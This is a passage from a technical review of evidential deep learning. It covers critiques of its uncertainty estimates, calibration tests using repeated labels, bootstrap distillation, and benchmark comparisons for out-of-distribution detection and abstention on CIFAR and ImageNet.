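All of this concerned losses already in use, but Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could reward an honest report of second-order uncertainty. They considered a forecaster whose belief is a second-order distribution Q and who reports a distribution R. The forecaster works out the expected loss of R by drawing a chance of heads from Q, drawing a result from that chance, and comparing the result with R. The loss is proper if reporting R = Q always gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report ties with it.

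Much of the answer follows from this definition. Under the belief Q, the probability of heads on one toss is simply the mean of Q, say m, so the expected loss of a report R is

m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails).

The expected loss does not depend on the spread of Q. A forecaster who believes Beta(1, 1) and one who believes Beta(501, 501) expect the same loss from every possible report, because both distributions have mean 1/2. Any report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, so no loss can make reporting the true belief the only best choice for both.

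The theorem that Bengs and colleagues state for classification goes further. It says that a loss cannot be even weakly proper if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the loss is almost continuous and is lower exactly when the report gives the observed class a higher mean probability. The second is that the loss sometimes favours a report with a lower mean probability for the observed class, as a strong penalty towards the flat distribution can, and that a further inequality holds for the losses on the remaining classes. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that some conceivable losses meet neither condition. A parallel theorem covers regression, and the loss of deep evidential regression meets its second condition.

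The first condition excludes too much as printed. For a coin, a loss equal to the Brier score of the report's mean meets the condition, yet an honest report always achieves the lowest expected loss, so the rule is weakly proper. But the rule is useless for measuring doubt, because every report with the right mean has the same expected loss as the honest one. The simpler argument above therefore gives the conclusion that matters without any conditions on the loss.

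Shen and colleagues objected that the 2023 result is limited because it assumes a loss computed from outcomes, while evidential objectives can be written as divergences between two second-order distributions. The objection is sound for distillation from an ensemble, which supplies samples of probability vectors, but not for a network trained on labels alone, where λ sets the width of the target distribution.

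### Comparing with retrained networks

So far the standard for good uncertainty has been how it changes with more data. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposed a target for its size. To find the target, one trains an ordinary network many times, each time on a fresh set of N examples, and records the probability it predicts for some input x. The distribution of these predictions is the reference distribution at x, and an evidential network trained once on N examples should ideally output something close to it. For example, if the "network" reports the observed frequency of heads, the reference distribution for a fair coin has a standard deviation of 0.16 at ten tosses and 0.016 at 1,000. The Beta distribution for the coin with 500 heads and 500 tails also has a standard deviation of 0.016.

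Jürgens and colleagues then sorted evidential losses by where they average over the predicted distribution. An inner loss averages the probabilities first and then scores the result. In classification, this loss depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet, so parameters of (0.7, 0.3), (7, 3) and (700, 300) all get the same loss, and training does not favor any of them. The trade-off between ν and β in deep evidential regression is another example of this non-uniqueness. For counts, such as bicycle rentals per hour, the usual second-order distribution is a Gamma, and the inner loss has a unique optimum. However, that optimum is the Gamma that best fits the scatter of the counts, and its width is unrelated to the reference distribution.

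An outer loss scores each possible probability vector and then averages the scores. For a flexible enough network, one optimum of this loss is a spike at every training input. This extends the 2022 result from coins to whole networks, and to regression and counts. In the 2018 paper, the loss log S − log α_c is an inner loss, while the squared-error loss and the averaged cross-entropy are outer losses.

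A penalty removes the ties in the first type and prevents the collapse in the second. Jürgens and colleagues show that training with it is equivalent to fixing the total uncertainty over all training inputs at a level set by λ, which they call an uncertainty budget. The network can shift uncertainty between inputs, but the researcher sets the total by choosing λ. Their theorem is fairly weak. It establishes that for any data source there is some λ and some input at which the prediction differs from the reference, which leaves open whether a better λ would match. Finding such a λ would require knowing the reference distribution, and the example of the two named coins suggests that one value will seldom suit every input.

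### The sine experiment

To test how much this matters in practice, they built a classification problem with one input, x, and two classes. The probability of the first class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, where this probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5. They trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. To get the reference distribution, they resampled the training set 100 times and trained an ordinary network on each sample. The evidential networks had the same two hidden layers of 32 units, but output the two parameters of a Beta distribution instead of one probability.

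Without a penalty, the outer loss gave very narrow 95% intervals at all three sample sizes. With λ = 0.01, the intervals widened but still differed substantially from the reference, especially between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. The inner loss gave wider intervals in the plotted run, but another run on the same data could look very different. Across six values of λ from 0 to 0.5, the average distance between the predicted and reference distributions stayed relatively high both inside and outside the range of the data, with no clear improvement at any λ.

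In a second test, they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different random starting weights, for up to 15,000 epochs. Under the outer loss, the Beta parameters were still growing at the end of training. Under the inner loss, they varied widely between runs. A penalty slowed the growth in the first case and greatly reduced the variation in the second, but more stable answers are not necessarily correct.

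These networks are tiny, but a small artificial problem is hard to avoid because the reference distribution requires fresh training sets from a known source. The researchers criticize the uncertainty values themselves, but do not dispute that evidential methods can rank inputs well.

### Is the reference the right standard?

A Bayesian would object that the reference distribution describes datasets that might have been collected, when the question is what to conclude from the one at hand. For example, if a coin always lands heads, every sample of three tosses is all heads, so the reference distribution puts all its probability on 1 and shows no uncertainty. But nobody should be certain after three tosses. With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives Beta(4, 1), which has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

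The reference depends on the network's architecture, loss and training algorithm. Jürgens and colleagues claim only that an evidential network with comparable choices should match it, not that it is the true epistemic uncertainty. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) widened the definition to include the randomness of training, by varying the starting weights as well as the dataset. For real data, where fresh samples are unavailable, they suggest splitting the dataset into separate parts and training on each.

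Like disagreement in an ensemble, even the wider version measures only how much the predictions vary, so it misses any mistake that all the networks share. In the sine problem, the true probability falls to 0.1 at x = 0.75, and no training set drawn from the first half of the range would show that. Jiménez and colleagues argue that current methods are incomplete because they leave out this shared error, or bias.

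The evidential losses also fail the Bayesian standard. With a fixed λ on every example, a coin's predicted uncertainty does not track the number of tosses, although it should under both Bayes' rule and the reference distribution. Bengs and colleagues concluded in both of their papers that learning at the second level has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which then influences the resulting uncertainty.

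### Testing the spread

Later work asked whether an existing network's uncertainty can at least be checked. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, extended calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, to second-order predictions. A predictor is "epistemically calibrated" if, among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the share in the class equals that distribution's mean. Hoarau shows that an equivalent condition is

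average of (r − φ)² = variance of φ,

where r is the observed share and φ is a probability drawn from the predicted distribution. This looks like a test of the variance, but the left side always equals the variance plus (r − mean)². The variances cancel, and the condition again says only that the mean is right. For a large group of fair coins, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(501, 501) both pass.

The test is still stricter than ordinary calibration. It can detect when a predictor's predictions of 0.7 are right on average only because they are too high when it is confident and too low when it is doubtful. In Hoarau's experiments on CIFAR-10, random forests did worst among the methods suited to the test, while dropout sampling did well. None of these methods was an evidential network.

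Properly testing the spread requires more than one label per input. In the bag where half the coins land heads 20% of the time and half 80%, one toss per coin gives 50% heads, as fair coins would. If each coin is tossed twice, both tosses land heads 34% of the time, compared with 25% for fair coins. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.25, from 0.34 gives 0.09, the variance of the chance of heads across the bag. Pairs of labels therefore provide some of the second-order information that single labels lack.

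Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, developed a theory of calibration based on repeated labels for the same input. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, worked out how many pairs of labels are needed to test this calibration when there are two classes. They grouped inputs by the mean and variance that a predictor reports, and compared these with the observed share of positive labels and the share of pairs in which both labels are positive. To make the estimate reliable without sorting predictions into bins, they added a little random noise to the predictor's outputs. The estimate's error then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, and they proved that no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The guarantee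 applies to the noisy outputs, so a user has to deploy those.

The same pairs can correct a bad predictor. Ciosek and colleagues trained 20 networks on only 24 examples, so the variance between them barely tracked the true variance, with a correlation of 0.10. A correction fitted on 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04. In a simulated clinic deciding which borderline patients to send to a specialist panel, the uncorrected values ranked the patients properly but were too low, so once the clinic required the expected benefit to exceed a modest threshold, it stopped referring the group that the panel could help.

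The correction would also work on an evidential network's outputs, although they did not test it on one. It measures how much the true probability varies among inputs that the predictor treats alike. This differs somewhat from doubt about a single input after limited training, and a predictor that treats distinct inputs alike would show such variation even with unlimited data.

Independent repeat labels are also often unavailable. Ahdritz and colleagues name crowd-sourced labelling and distillation as suitable settings, but warn that the data needed can grow quickly with the number of classes and of labels per input. Several doctors can read the same retinal photograph, but their disagreement measures variation in their opinions, not in the disease. A pedestrian at a kerb either crosses or doesn't, so only one outcome can be recorded for that moment.

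## What evidential losses teach a network instead, 2024 to 2026

Labels alone cannot train a network to estimate how uncertain its own probabilities are, yet a trained evidential network outputs a total strength S for every input. Shen and colleagues found that, for most of the common losses, S depends on the regularizer strength λ, which the researcher picks before training, and not on the amount of data.

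### One objective behind several losses

The losses have different origins. Reversed prior networks minimise the divergence from the prediction to a Dirichlet that the researcher sets by hand. Posterior networks minimise average cross-entropy minus a multiple of the entropy, which Charpentier and colleagues took from a general theory of updating beliefs. Belief matching, which Joo, Chung and Seo proposed in 2020, comes from variational inference, a technique that replaces an intractable posterior with the closest distribution in a simpler family. Its loss for an image with label y is

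E[−log π_y] + λ × KL(Q ‖ Dir(α₀)),

where Q is the predicted Dirichlet, π is a probability vector drawn from Q, and α₀ holds the starting parameters, usually all 1.

Shen and colleagues proved that the three objectives are equivalent on familiar inputs. Dividing the loss by λ doesn't change which Q is best, and it gives the label a weight of 1/λ. The density of Dir(α₀) is proportional to the product of the terms πₖ^(α₀ₖ−1), so multiplying it by π_y^(1/λ) only raises the exponent for class y. The two parts of the loss therefore merge into one:

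KL(Q ‖ Dir(α₀ with 1/λ added for class y)) + a constant.

This is the objective of a reversed prior network. With λ = 0.01, it treats a single label as 100 observations.

### A target without the sample size

Suppose images like x carry label k with true probability ηₖ(x). Averaged over the labels, the exponent for class k is α₀ₖ + ηₖ(x)/λ − 1. The average loss is then, up to a constant, the divergence from Q to the Dirichlet with those exponents. A divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible output is

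αₖ = α₀ₖ + ηₖ(x)/λ.

The resulting vacuity does not depend on the number of training examples. With ten classes, a flat prior and λ = 0.01, an image that is certainly a cat gets a Dirichlet parameter of 101 for cat and 1 for every other class. An image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog gets 51 for each and 1 for the other eight. Both images have a total strength of 110 and a vacuity of 10/110, or about 0.09.

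With the squared-error loss and a penalty on the whole Dirichlet, the target distribution is instead a bell curve around the true probabilities, cut off where a probability would fall below zero. λ again sets the width, and the network outputs the Dirichlet that fits this curve best. The theorem doesn't cover Fisher-information EDL, which weights its loss by the network's own output, or the original 2018 penalty, which leaves out the correct class. But the main conclusion holds under weaker assumptions. If a loss is an average over examples of any quantity that depends only on the output and the label, then the best output at x depends only on the label probabilities at x, not on the sample size.

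Even in posterior networks, which multiply each class's density by the number of training images in that class, the encoder can cancel the multiplication because it trains together with the density model. If the training set doubles, the encoder can stretch each of two feature dimensions by a factor of 1.41, which halves the density and restores the old evidence.

The theorem describes the best output with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, so sample size could still have some effect in a real network. Carlotti and colleagues partly addressed this by proving that if a flexible network exactly minimises the loss on a finite training set, every training image gets 1/λ units of evidence, all for its observed label. With a flat prior, the vacuity is then K/(K + 1/λ), the same as with unlimited data.

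Both results apply only to familiar inputs. An input that never occurs in training adds nothing to the average loss, so the loss is the same whatever the network outputs for it. The network's output for such an input depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the path of training, unless the researcher adds OOD examples to the training data.

### What happens as the training set grows

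Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on image sets of different sizes and measured epistemic uncertainty as the average mutual information on held-out images. Accuracy rose with more data, but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant and never approached zero. They found the same pattern in a toy problem with three clusters of points in a plane.

The reported aleatoric uncertainty also changed with λ in the experiments, although it should depend only on how random the labels are. The table uses the fixed target to show how much it changes. It gives the ideal output when there are ten classes and the image's label is certain. The true aleatoric uncertainty is then zero, and the largest possible value is 2.30.

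| λ | Total strength | Vacuity | Reported aleatoric uncertainty | Reported epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

A small λ nearly corrects the values in the aleatoric column, so the aleatoric error is the less serious fault. But it also pushes the values in the epistemic column towards zero, however little data there is. Shen and colleagues used a default λ of 0.0001 for the methods with a regularizer.

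### A detector rather than a measure of ignorance

If the total strength isn't a count of evidence, the success of these networks at spotting unfamiliar inputs needs another explanation. Shen and colleagues found one in energy-based detection, a method that Liu, Wang, Owens and Li published in 2020. It takes an ordinary classifier's scores and computes the energy

−log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.41, while scores of 12, 11 and 10 give −12.41, so the energy keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. Training adds two penalties to the cross-entropy, one when a familiar input's energy is above a chosen threshold and another when an unfamiliar input's energy is below a second, higher threshold.

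In an evidential network whose Dirichlet parameters are exponentials of the scores, the energy is −log S. The fixed target pulls S towards about 1/λ on familiar inputs, and OOD training, if used, pulls S towards K on unfamiliar ones. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, these values of S correspond to energy thresholds of −4.6 and −2.3. The evidential and energy methods therefore train a network to do almost the same thing, though the energy method does not use a distribution over probabilities.

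Further tests supported this reading. Shen and colleagues replaced the KL objective with the squared error between the logarithms of the network's outputs and those of the target parameters. The networks behaved much as before on both unfamiliar and ambiguous images, so their performance didn't depend on the Dirichlet mathematics in the loss. In the toy problem, belief matching couldn't separate the clusters from the empty space around them. Density models and OOD training data made that separation possible.

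A detector only needs S to be larger on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a ten-class network gives every familiar image a total strength S of 110 and every unfamiliar one 60. S then separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But the vacuity of the unfamiliar images is only 0.17. In subjective logic, that would mean 83% of the belief mass rests on evidence for particular classes, which the network doesn't have for kinds of objects it wasn't trained on.

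Tuning for detection makes this worse. Shen and colleagues tried four values of λ on CIFAR-10, from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and smaller values consistently gave better detection. The best setting for detection is therefore the one whose target for familiar images is closest to complete certainty.

### Bayesian readings of the same loss

Several replies derive the evidential loss from Bayesian principles. Carlotti and colleagues had already done this in February 2026 and reached a critical conclusion. They proved that evidential training, with the penalty on the whole Dirichlet, approximates Bayes' rule in a model where every training image has its own unknown probability vector and one observed label. This is like having a different coin for every image and tossing each coin once. A million more images would add a million coins, but no more tosses of the earlier ones. With λ = 1, Bayes' rule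 adds one observation to the starting parameters, and with λ = 0.01, it counts that observation a hundred times.

The loss can therefore be properly Bayesian even though its uncertainty never shrinks with more data. Bayes' rule gives the right answer for that model, but the model doesn't include the fact that similar images have similar label probabilities, which is what makes learning possible. The network shares information between images when it learns the probabilities, but the total strength doesn't reflect how much it shared. This is why the density-based method of Carlotti and colleagues multiplies the predicted probabilities by an estimate of how many training examples lie near the input. Its uncertainty falls as data accumulate.

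Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, use almost the same mathematics to defend evidential deep learning. They interpret evidence as a Bayesian count that gives each label a weight of 1/λ. They also argue that vacuity measures distributional uncertainty, Malinin and Gales's term for a mismatch between an input and the training data. They show that for large S the mutual information is close to (K − 1)/(2S), and so roughly proportional to vacuity. They concede that neither quantity goes to zero with infinite data.

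Under that interpretation, vacuity need not shrink as training data grows, because more photographs of cats don't change whether a new photograph resembles the training set. The reply is coherent, but a measure of mismatch matters most on unfamiliar inputs, for which the loss sets no target. In support of their interpretation, Liu and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 images with snow, noise and other effects, and found that vacuity, mutual information and variance rose together. These three measures largely have to agree, since they all fall as S rises. The more informative result is that an ensemble's disagreement followed a different trend, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that it measures doubt about the model rather than mismatch.

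Their own method also changes the weight of a label during training, by dividing a constant by the accumulated total strength of past outputs. They describe this as controlling the effective sample size. But the weight falls the longer the network trains, regardless of how many different images it has seen.

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, object to the 2018 penalty because it leaves evidence for the correct class free to grow. Their variational derivation penalises all the classes. They also replace the network's last layer with one that compares the direction of an image's features with a learned direction for each class:

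eₖ = softplus(γ × (cosine similarity − m)),

where the network learns γ and m. If γ is 20 and m is 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 gives 8 units of evidence, a similarity of 0.2 gives almost none, and no image can get more than about 10 for any class. An image with unusually large features can no longer produce a huge amount of evidence by size alone, which is a practical improvement.

Tang and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the loss on training images and the loss on new ones. The bound tightens in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training examples, but this doesn't imply that the reported uncertainty shrinks. They use the squared-error loss that Shen and colleagues analysed, so the weight on the penalty determines the ideal output. They set that weight to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for images of blood cells. They use the same bound to justify starting every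 Dirichlet parameter at 1, since it is tightest when those parameters are small. But they had already ruled out values below 1, so the number 1 comes from that restriction.

### Softmax as an evidential network

In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) simplify the loss by applying cross-entropy or squared error to the Dirichlet's mean instead of averaging it over the whole Dirichlet. They prove that for smooth losses, the difference between the averaged and simplified versions shrinks at least as fast as 1/(S + 1), where S is the sum of the Dirichlet's parameters. For cross-entropy, the proof also requires the correct class's probability to stay away from zero. With parameters of (9, 2, 1) and the first class correct, the two cross-entropies differ by 0.014. With (90, 20, 10), they differ by 0.001.

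An ordinary softmax classifier is then a special case in which the Dirichlet parameters are the exponentials of its scores, with no constant added. This makes evidential learning simpler to implement, but the loss does not depend on the total strength S. Multiplying all the parameters by a thousand leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels cannot determine S at any sample size.

On recordings of 30 spoken words, Hayta and colleagues let networks abstain until 99.9% of the accepted answers were correct. When they used vacuity to choose which recordings to reject, a network trained with the averaged cross-entropy alone correctly answered 47% of all recordings. Adding the 2018 penalty raised this to 82%, and a network trained with the simplified cross-entropy and no penalty reached 84%. Ranking these last two networks' answers by entropy instead gave the same percentages, and a plain softmax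 network reached 88% with entropy.

### Evidence as a heuristic

Another way to defend evidential learning is to accept the proofs and claim less for it. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) model the chance of a click on a search result as the chance that the user looks at that position times the chance that the result is relevant. They use evidential learning to learn a Beta distribution for each factor. They show that their own objective has the usual flaw, since a spike at the most likely value is always an optimum.

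They keep the method anyway, citing Nis Meinert and colleagues' argument that evidential learning is a useful heuristic and a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, though not an exact measure. They also describe adding an entropy term for the Beta distributions to keep them from collapsing. Their likelihood combines all the clicks on an item before averaging, but the entropy term counts only once per item, so more clicks should narrow the distribution if the term's weight is small enough. This is closer to Bayes' rule than applying a penalty to every example. It works because search engines show the same item many times, whereas such repetition can't be assumed when classifying photographs.

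A richer distribution doesn't by itself make the uncertainty depend on the amount of data. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, extend their earlier mixture of Dirichlets by letting each class add its own amount of extra evidence to a shared set of parameters. They prove that the mixture's epistemic uncertainty splits into the uncertainty within each Dirichlet and the uncertainty due to differences between them. The split shows where the uncertainty in a prediction comes from, but it describes a single network's output, and nothing in it makes either part shrink as the training set grows.

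### Learning the spread from many networks

Shen and colleagues trace the whole problem to evidential learning's use of a single set of weights. A full Bayesian treatment has a distribution over the network's weights, which narrows as data accumulate. Without that distribution, an evidential network has nothing from which to learn how much uncertainty the data leave, so the spread has to come from λ. They propose using distillation, which means training many networks first and then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Each of the original networks supplies a whole probability vector for every training image, a kind of sample that labels cannot provide.

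Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to a photograph showing a cat rather than a dog. The Beta with the same mean and variance has parameters of about (21.4, 9.2). If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.7 and 0.95, the parameters are about (2.8, 1.2). The mean is 0.7 in both cases, but the vacuity rises from 0.07 to 0.50. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) fits a Dirichlet to an ensemble's outputs by matching means and variances in this way. Distillation trains a single network to predict the parameters by maximising the Dirichlet's density at the ensemble's probability vectors, so later predictions need only one pass.

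The spread depends on how the networks differ. Earlier work varied the networks through random starting weights or dropout. Shen and colleagues proposed a version of the bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on resampled data. They drew 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training images, trained a network on each, and distilled the results into one network. This network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, whereas that of the other evidential methods had stayed flat.

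The critics had asked for a steady fall, but here too the size may be wrong. If a coin lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, the share of heads in random subsets of 800 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.008. Across fresh sets of 1,000 tosses it would be 0.016. The subsets overlap so much that they show only half of the true variation, although both figures shrink at the same rate as the number of tosses grows. Networks also differ for reasons other than their data, so the correction for a real classifier is unknown.

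The main drawback is having to train 100 networks instead of one. Training fewer saves time, but detection improved as Shen and colleagues raised the number from 5 to 100, especially on harder tasks. Distillation can also have difficulty converging when there are very many classes. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) describes a remedy that summarises the group's predictions for each image as one Dirichlet, then uses the reversed divergence to train the single network to match it.

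Distillation does not fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The single network learns only from the group's predictions on training images. The group may disagree strongly about a photograph unlike these, but the single network was not trained on that disagreement, so its output is again an extrapolation.

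## The record on detecting unfamiliar inputs and on abstaining

Most tests of evidential networks on images measure only how well an uncertainty score ranks inputs. A network can rank inputs well even if its evidence isn't a count of anything, so good results on these tests are compatible with the proofs about what networks learn from these losses. A score that ranks inputs well for one task can also rank them poorly for another.

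### Which score suits which task

Error detection and abstention require a measure of total uncertainty, such as the entropy of the projected probabilities or one minus the highest probability, whereas OOD detection requires a measure of missing evidence, such as vacuity, mutual information or the differential entropy of the Dirichlet. For example, an animal classifier should abstain on a blurred photograph that people label "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. But if the training set contained thousands of similar photographs, an OOD detector should not flag this one.

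Error detection and abstention can use the same ranking, but researchers evaluate them differently. The AUROC for errors measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones, regardless of how many are wrong. The curve of accuracy against the share of abstentions also depends on how accurate the classifier is when it answers everything.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, worked out the ideal score for each task. For abstention, it is the expected loss of the network's answer. This is the sum of the aleatoric uncertainty and the "regret", the extra loss compared with the best possible classifier. The blurred photograph has a high expected loss but no regret, because no classifier could do better. A clear photograph of a cat that the network labels "dog" has high regret. If a designer wants to limit both the loss and the regret on accepted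 inputs, the ideal score is a weighted average of aleatoric uncertainty and regret, with at least half the weight on regret.

The ideal score for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the ratio of an input's density in the OOD source to its density in the training source. This ratio doesn't depend on the labels, and it changes with the OOD source. If some type of image makes up 1% of the training data, 10% of one OOD collection and 0.1% of another, its ratio is 10 for the first collection and 0.1 for the second. Therefore, no single score can be ideal for every OOD dataset.

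Paplhám and colleagues also compared 14 methods on images that each had many human labels. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10H, has about 51 labels for every CIFAR-10 test image. Some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another, although each task's ranking stayed stable when the researchers repeated the training.

### Attacks on Dirichlet networks, 2021

In 2021, Anna-Kathrin Kopetzki and colleagues, including all three developers of the posterior network, published the first large study of Dirichlet networks under adversarial attack. They made small changes to inputs, some designed to change the predicted class and others to change the uncertainty. Under attack, the networks' uncertainty was unreliable for recognising errors, detecting the altered inputs and separating familiar inputs from OOD ones.

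Training on attacked inputs helped only a little. Median smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes the median of the outputs, helped more. But it needs many passes per input, which gives up an evidential network's main practical advantage of needing only one. The scores from the later benchmarks described below apply only to images that nobody has altered to deceive the network.

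### Nine evidential networks on small photographs, 2024

Shen and colleagues compared eight existing methods and their own bootstrap version on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The OOD images were house numbers, pictures of clothing, object photographs from Tiny ImageNet and corrupted versions of the CIFAR photographs. The table gives averages over these four sources for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with images ranked by mutual information. For error detection, it gives the AUROC with answers ranked by their highest class probability.

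| Method | OOD, AUROC | OOD, precision-recall area | Errors, CIFAR-10 | Errors, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network, 2019 | 0.760 | 0.717 | 0.866 | 0.818 | 57.9 |
| Belief matching | 0.943 | 0.932 | 0.900 | 0.826 | 54.3 |
| Posterior network | 0.918 | 0.883 | 0.892 | 0.826 | 58.0 |
| Natural posterior network | 0.200 | 0.420 | 0.864 | 0.822 | 56.0 |
| 2018 method | 0.929 | 0.904 | 0.897 | 0.849 | 62.9 |
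| Fisher-information EDL | 0.899 | 0.832 | 0.904 | 0.861 | 55.9 |
| Distilled from an ensemble | 0.933 | 0.901 | 0.896 | 0.853 | 65.0 |
| Distilled from dropout samples | 0.878 | 0.816 | 0.893 | 0.844 | 61.0 |
| Distilled from bootstrap networks | 0.949 | 0.920 | 0.902 | 0.857 | 65.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the bootstrap version has the highest AUROC for OOD detection, but belief matching, which needs only one network, scores almost as high. Distillation helps more on CIFAR-100, where the network distilled from an ensemble averaged 0.757, compared with 0.706 for the best methods without distillation. Ranking the images by differential entropy instead gave 0.809 and 0.704. Shen and colleagues report that their bootstrap version also clearly outperformed the older methods on CIFAR-100.

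A distilled network's performance depends on the source of the predictions it learns from. The network distilled from dropout samples averaged 0.588 on CIFAR-100 and scored 0.316, worse than guessing, on corrupted photographs. The benchmark included no ordinary classifier or ensemble, so it doesn't measure how much of an ensemble's performance the distilled network kept.

Density models and OOD training images, the two main additions to the basic evidential method, brought no clear benefit. The posterior network did slightly worse than belief matching. The natural posterior network had an AUROC of 0.20, which means that in four out of five pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution image, it gave the OOD image the lower uncertainty. Measuring uncertainty by differential entropy raised its AUROC to 0.63, still the lowest of the nine.

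Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with only two features and plotted them to see why density models might fail. The density model gave high uncertainty to empty regions, as intended, but the encoder had placed the OOD images among the familiar ones, and a density model cannot separate images with the same features.

The prior network was trained with OOD images, but these did not always help. For CIFAR-100, the OOD training images came from Tiny ImageNet, yet the network's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 0.616, compared with 0.737 for the 2018 method, which was trained without OOD images. Shen and colleagues traced much of the problem to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch of images. Removing these layers improved OOD detection, which may explain why earlier papers disagreed about how well prior networks work.

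### How the metric and the test images change a ranking

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on how common OOD inputs are. Random guessing scores about 0.5 if half the inputs are OOD, but about 0.09 if one in eleven is. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. The precision-recall area also falls sharply if the detector ranks a few familiar images as the most likely to be OOD.

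On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on which of these metrics is used. The bootstrap network scores higher than belief matching on AUROC (0.949 to 0.943) but lower on area under the precision-recall curve (0.920 to 0.932). The network distilled from an ensemble and the 2018 method also swap ranks between the two metrics.

For error detection, the area under the precision-recall curve can be higher when a classifier makes more mistakes. The natural posterior network had the highest area of the nine methods on CIFAR-10, at 0.544, but the lowest AUROC. It had more errors to find because it misclassified 16.8% of the images, compared with 10.1% for the 2018 method. The AUROC does not measure how many errors a classifier makes. By that measure, Fisher-information EDL was the best at detecting its own errors on CIFAR-100, but it was almost ten percentage points less accurate than the bootstrap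 network. A user who needs correct answers would probably do better with the bootstrap network.

Changing the unfamiliar images can affect results as much as changing the metric. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the posterior network beat the 2018 method on images of house numbers by 0.759 to 0.687 but lost on Tiny ImageNet by 0.644 to 0.737. Scores could also vary widely between runs. On corrupted photographs, the posterior network averaged 0.579 over five runs, with a reported margin of ±0.116.

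Detection performance also depends on the formula used for epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues used an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 to detect CIFAR-100 images. The same ensemble had an AUROC of 0.901 with mutual information and 0.799 with a measure based on the members' chosen classes. The second measure is zero whenever all the members choose the same class, however much their probabilities differ. For abstention, the corresponding measures of total uncertainty gave almost identical results.

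### Comparisons with ensembles and feature detectors, 2026

Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods, including ordinary networks, ensembles and evidential networks. They also included a feature-density detector, which fits a normal distribution to each class's features in a trained classifier and treats low density as a sign of an unfamiliar image. They were not proposing an evidential method themselves, but they are not entirely neutral, since team member Eyke Hüllermeier also co-wrote several critiques of evidential learning.

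For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the similar OOD images came from CIFAR-100, and the different ones were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the similar images showed objects outside its 1,000 classes, and the different ones were textures and photographs of plants and animals. The abstention score is the average accuracy over all rates of abstention. The row from Shen and colleagues shows the average over their four OOD sources.

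| Test | Network | Run by | 2018 method | Posterior network | Ordinary network | Ensemble | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar images | ResNet-18 | Hofman and colleagues | 0.861 | 0.837 | 0.872 | 0.901 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-10, different images | ResNet-18 | Hofman and colleagues | 0.890 | 0.887 | 0.912 | 0.928 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-10, abstention | ResNet-18 | Hofman and colleagues | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
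| CIFAR-100, four OOD sources | Convolutional | Shen and colleagues | 0.669 | 0.673 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ImageNet, similar images | ResNet-50 | Hofman and colleagues | 0.735 | 0.547 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.681 |
| ImageNet, different images | ResNet-50 | Hofman and colleagues | 0.743 | 0.564 | 0.779 | 0.820 | 0.798 |
| ImageNet, abstention | ResNet-50 | Hofman and colleagues | 0.907 | 0.879 | 0.927 | 0.935 | 0.928 |

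On CIFAR-10, the 2018 method was close to the ordinary network at OOD detection. The gap on very different images, 0.022, is no larger than the variation between the method's three runs. With a single pass, the method did better than dropout sampling with 100 passes on similar images, 0.861 to 0.838, and about equally well on very different ones. But the ensemble and the feature-density detector did better than it on all three CIFAR-10 tests, and the feature-density detector also needs only one pass.

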